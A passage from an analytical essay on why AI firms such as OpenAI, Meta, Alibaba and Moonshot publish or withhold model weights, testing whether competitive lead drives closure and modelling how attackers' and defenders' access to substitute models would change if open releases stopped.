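| Date | Decision | Ahead of other open models? | Ahead of all rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 | Not by much, since others had rebuilt it | No |
| June 2020 | OpenAI hosts GPT-3 and keeps the weights | Yes | Yes |
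| July 2024 | Meta publishes Llama 3.1 | Yes | No |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Roughly level | No |
| April 2026 | Meta hosts Muse Spark and keeps the weights | Unclear | No |
| November 2026 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | No |
| November 2026 | Alibaba hosts Qwen4-Max and keeps the weights | Not on every test | No |

Meta and Moonshot both published while they were ahead of other open developers, so that kind of lead isn't enough to make a firm keep its models closed. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, but GPT-3 is the only model here that was clearly ahead of everything else, so it is weak evidence that a larger lead has that effect.

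### OpenAI closed, then partly reopened

OpenAI planned to become less open long before it had a product to protect. In a January 2016 email, which the company published in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment. This resembles the strategy Bostrom described a year later.

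GPT-3's release followed the plan. Habibi notes that the model was much more advanced than the open models of its day. But since announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had also set up a for-profit arm and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, so its position was not the only thing that had changed. Its stated reasons for hosting GPT-3 were revenue, the model's size and control over misuse, and all three could have applied to a firm in second place.

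OpenAI's partial return to openness is better evidence for the rule. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss. Chinese developers were already giving away models of about the same quality, so OpenAI gave up little exclusivity by doing the same. Two days after gpt-oss, it released GPT-5 without publishing the weights.

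OpenAI seems to apply something like the rule to each model separately. Google does much the same, publishing small models and keeping its flagships private. So measuring how far a firm's best published model is behind its best private one may be more useful than asking whether the firm is "open".

### Meta closed after falling behind

Meta is the hardest case to reconcile with the hypothesis. In 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in remarks that Habibi quotes that he did not expect LLaMA to bring in "a large amount of revenue in the near term". He wanted to build the technology into Meta's own products. In a July 2024 essay, he argued that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business.

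A year later, in July 2025, he was more guarded. He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to keep producing leading open models. On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which it offered through its own apps and an API but did not release as downloadable weights.

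Meta wasn't leading when it became less open with Muse Spark. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in 2025, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview the day before Muse Spark came out. Meta had been more open in 2024, when its models were closer to the frontier and ahead of other open ones. If leading made firms close, Meta would have been less open in 2024 than when it released Muse Spark.

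The rule can still explain Meta's shift if its profit from hosting models changed. Zuckerberg's argument in 2024 depended on Meta not selling access to its models, and an API lets it sell that access. But Meta may have decided to close its models for other reasons and only then started selling access. The size of the models and the fear of helping competitors are commercial reasons too. Safety may also have mattered, but Zuckerberg raised it as a general concern about future systems and didn't tie it to a particular danger in Muse Spark.

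### Alibaba's reversal over Qwen

Alibaba has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models but has usually withheld those of its largest, the Max series. It first published a Max model's weights in August 2026, with Qwen3.8-Max, but launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports that Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models but didn't mention publishing Max.

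Qwen4-Max was strong but didn't have a clear lead. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 on the others. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, gives two coding tests that show how mixed the results were:

| Coding test | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | Not given |
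| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

On the second test, Alibaba's closed model was well behind one that anyone could download. Quality alone would give customers little reason to pay for the closed model, so being in the lead is a poor explanation for why Alibaba withheld the weights.

Cost is a better explanation for keeping the weights closed. Alibaba redesigned three parts of the model and says that the average task on its internal office-work test now costs $1.67, down from $4.43. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens. If Alibaba can run Qwen4-Max more cheaply than its rivals can run their models, it may have an advantage that benchmark scores don't show, and publishing the weights would give the new design to every other cloud company. This is a guess, but it fits Alibaba's business of selling computing.

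Concerns about misuse and the law are weaker explanations for Alibaba's decision not to publish the model. Alibaba removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills and added training to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which would have made the model safer to publish. China had proposed export controls on some AI technologies a month earlier, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the proposal. Alibaba may be more cautious about the proposal because it is much larger and has more to lose from a dispute with regulators.

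It's too early to call this a permanent change. Alibaba went from closed to open and back within a few months, so it could publish Qwen4-Max next year.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, when the model was ahead of other open models and about two months behind the best closed one. It could have charged more for exclusive access to the best Chinese model, at least for a while. The rule can explain its choice if publishing the weights costs Moonshot little of its profit from hosting, which is plausible given the model's hardware demands. Openness is also part of Moonshot's brand, and the company announced its previous model, Kimi K3, as "open frontier intelligence".

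DeepSeek has made the firmest promise to stay open. In a 2024 interview its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company would not go closed, because any advantage from secrecy is temporary and openness attracts talented people. It has mostly kept to this, publishing R1 on the day of its release. But R1 was more than four months behind the best closed models, and the hypothesis would also predict that a follower publishes its model. By Bostrom's argument, Liang's promise is worth most if breaking it would carry a penalty, but a company can change its mind about its next model without one.

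The French company Mistral became known for its open models in 2023, but it offered Mistral Large only as a hosted service when the model launched in February 2024. The model was stronger than those Mistral had published but weaker than GPT-4. In October 2026, the company published the weights of Large 4. Mistral never led overall, so its need for revenue probably explains the closed period better than its competitive position does.

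The strongest test of the hypothesis hasn't happened, because no Chinese developer has yet had a clear overall lead. A firm such as Moonshot or DeepSeek would have to build a model several months ahead of everything from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If it still published the weights within a few weeks, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If it withheld them, the decision might instead be explained by a change in its government's policy, the model's hacking ability or the firm's hosting business.

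Smaller signs could appear before then. If Moonshot gets closer to the frontier and its wait before publishing grows from under two weeks to two months, and then to six, it may be gradually becoming less open without announcing a change of policy.

The rule can't settle whether leading firms will stay open. Nobody outside these firms knows how much adoption they gain from openness or how much profit they would lose, so people can make almost any decision fit the rule afterwards. The rule is most useful for showing what information is missing.

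### If the followers close too

If followers also stop publishing, both attackers and defenders will have fewer substitutes for the leaders' restricted models. Commey assigns a rate to each route to a substitute, such as theft, independent development or another firm's release, and adds the rates. Suppose open releases contribute 1.5 a year to everyone's rate. Theft and other routes add 0.5 for well-resourced attackers, 0.1 for ordinary defenders and nothing for casual attackers. The table shows each group's chance of having a substitute within a year.

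| Group | With open releases | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 86% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 80% | 10% |
| Casual attackers | 78% | 0% |

The rates are invented, but they show who would be most affected. Casual attackers lose their only route, which is the main security benefit. Well-resourced attackers are slowed a lot, but their chance compared with that of ordinary defenders goes from about equal to about four times as high.

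Defenders could still use hosted models for most of their work, but they would have no fallback when one refused, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Before the open models became too outdated to help, leading developers would need to arrange the private copies or emergency access that Commey suggests.

A defenders-first window would work better if attackers had fewer substitutes for the model. If selected defenders need 4.8 months on average to protect their systems, a one-year window has a 55% chance of giving them a useful head start when attackers wait an average of six months for a substitute, and a 79% chance when they wait two years. For a three-month window, the chance rises only from 38% to 44%, because the window often closes before the defenders finish.

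These figures assume that attackers cannot use a closed model. But a follower that keeps its weights private and hosts the model with weak safeguards still provides a substitute to any customer it accepts, although it can cut that customer off later. Attackers will also keep GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro even if the developers of those models never publish another.
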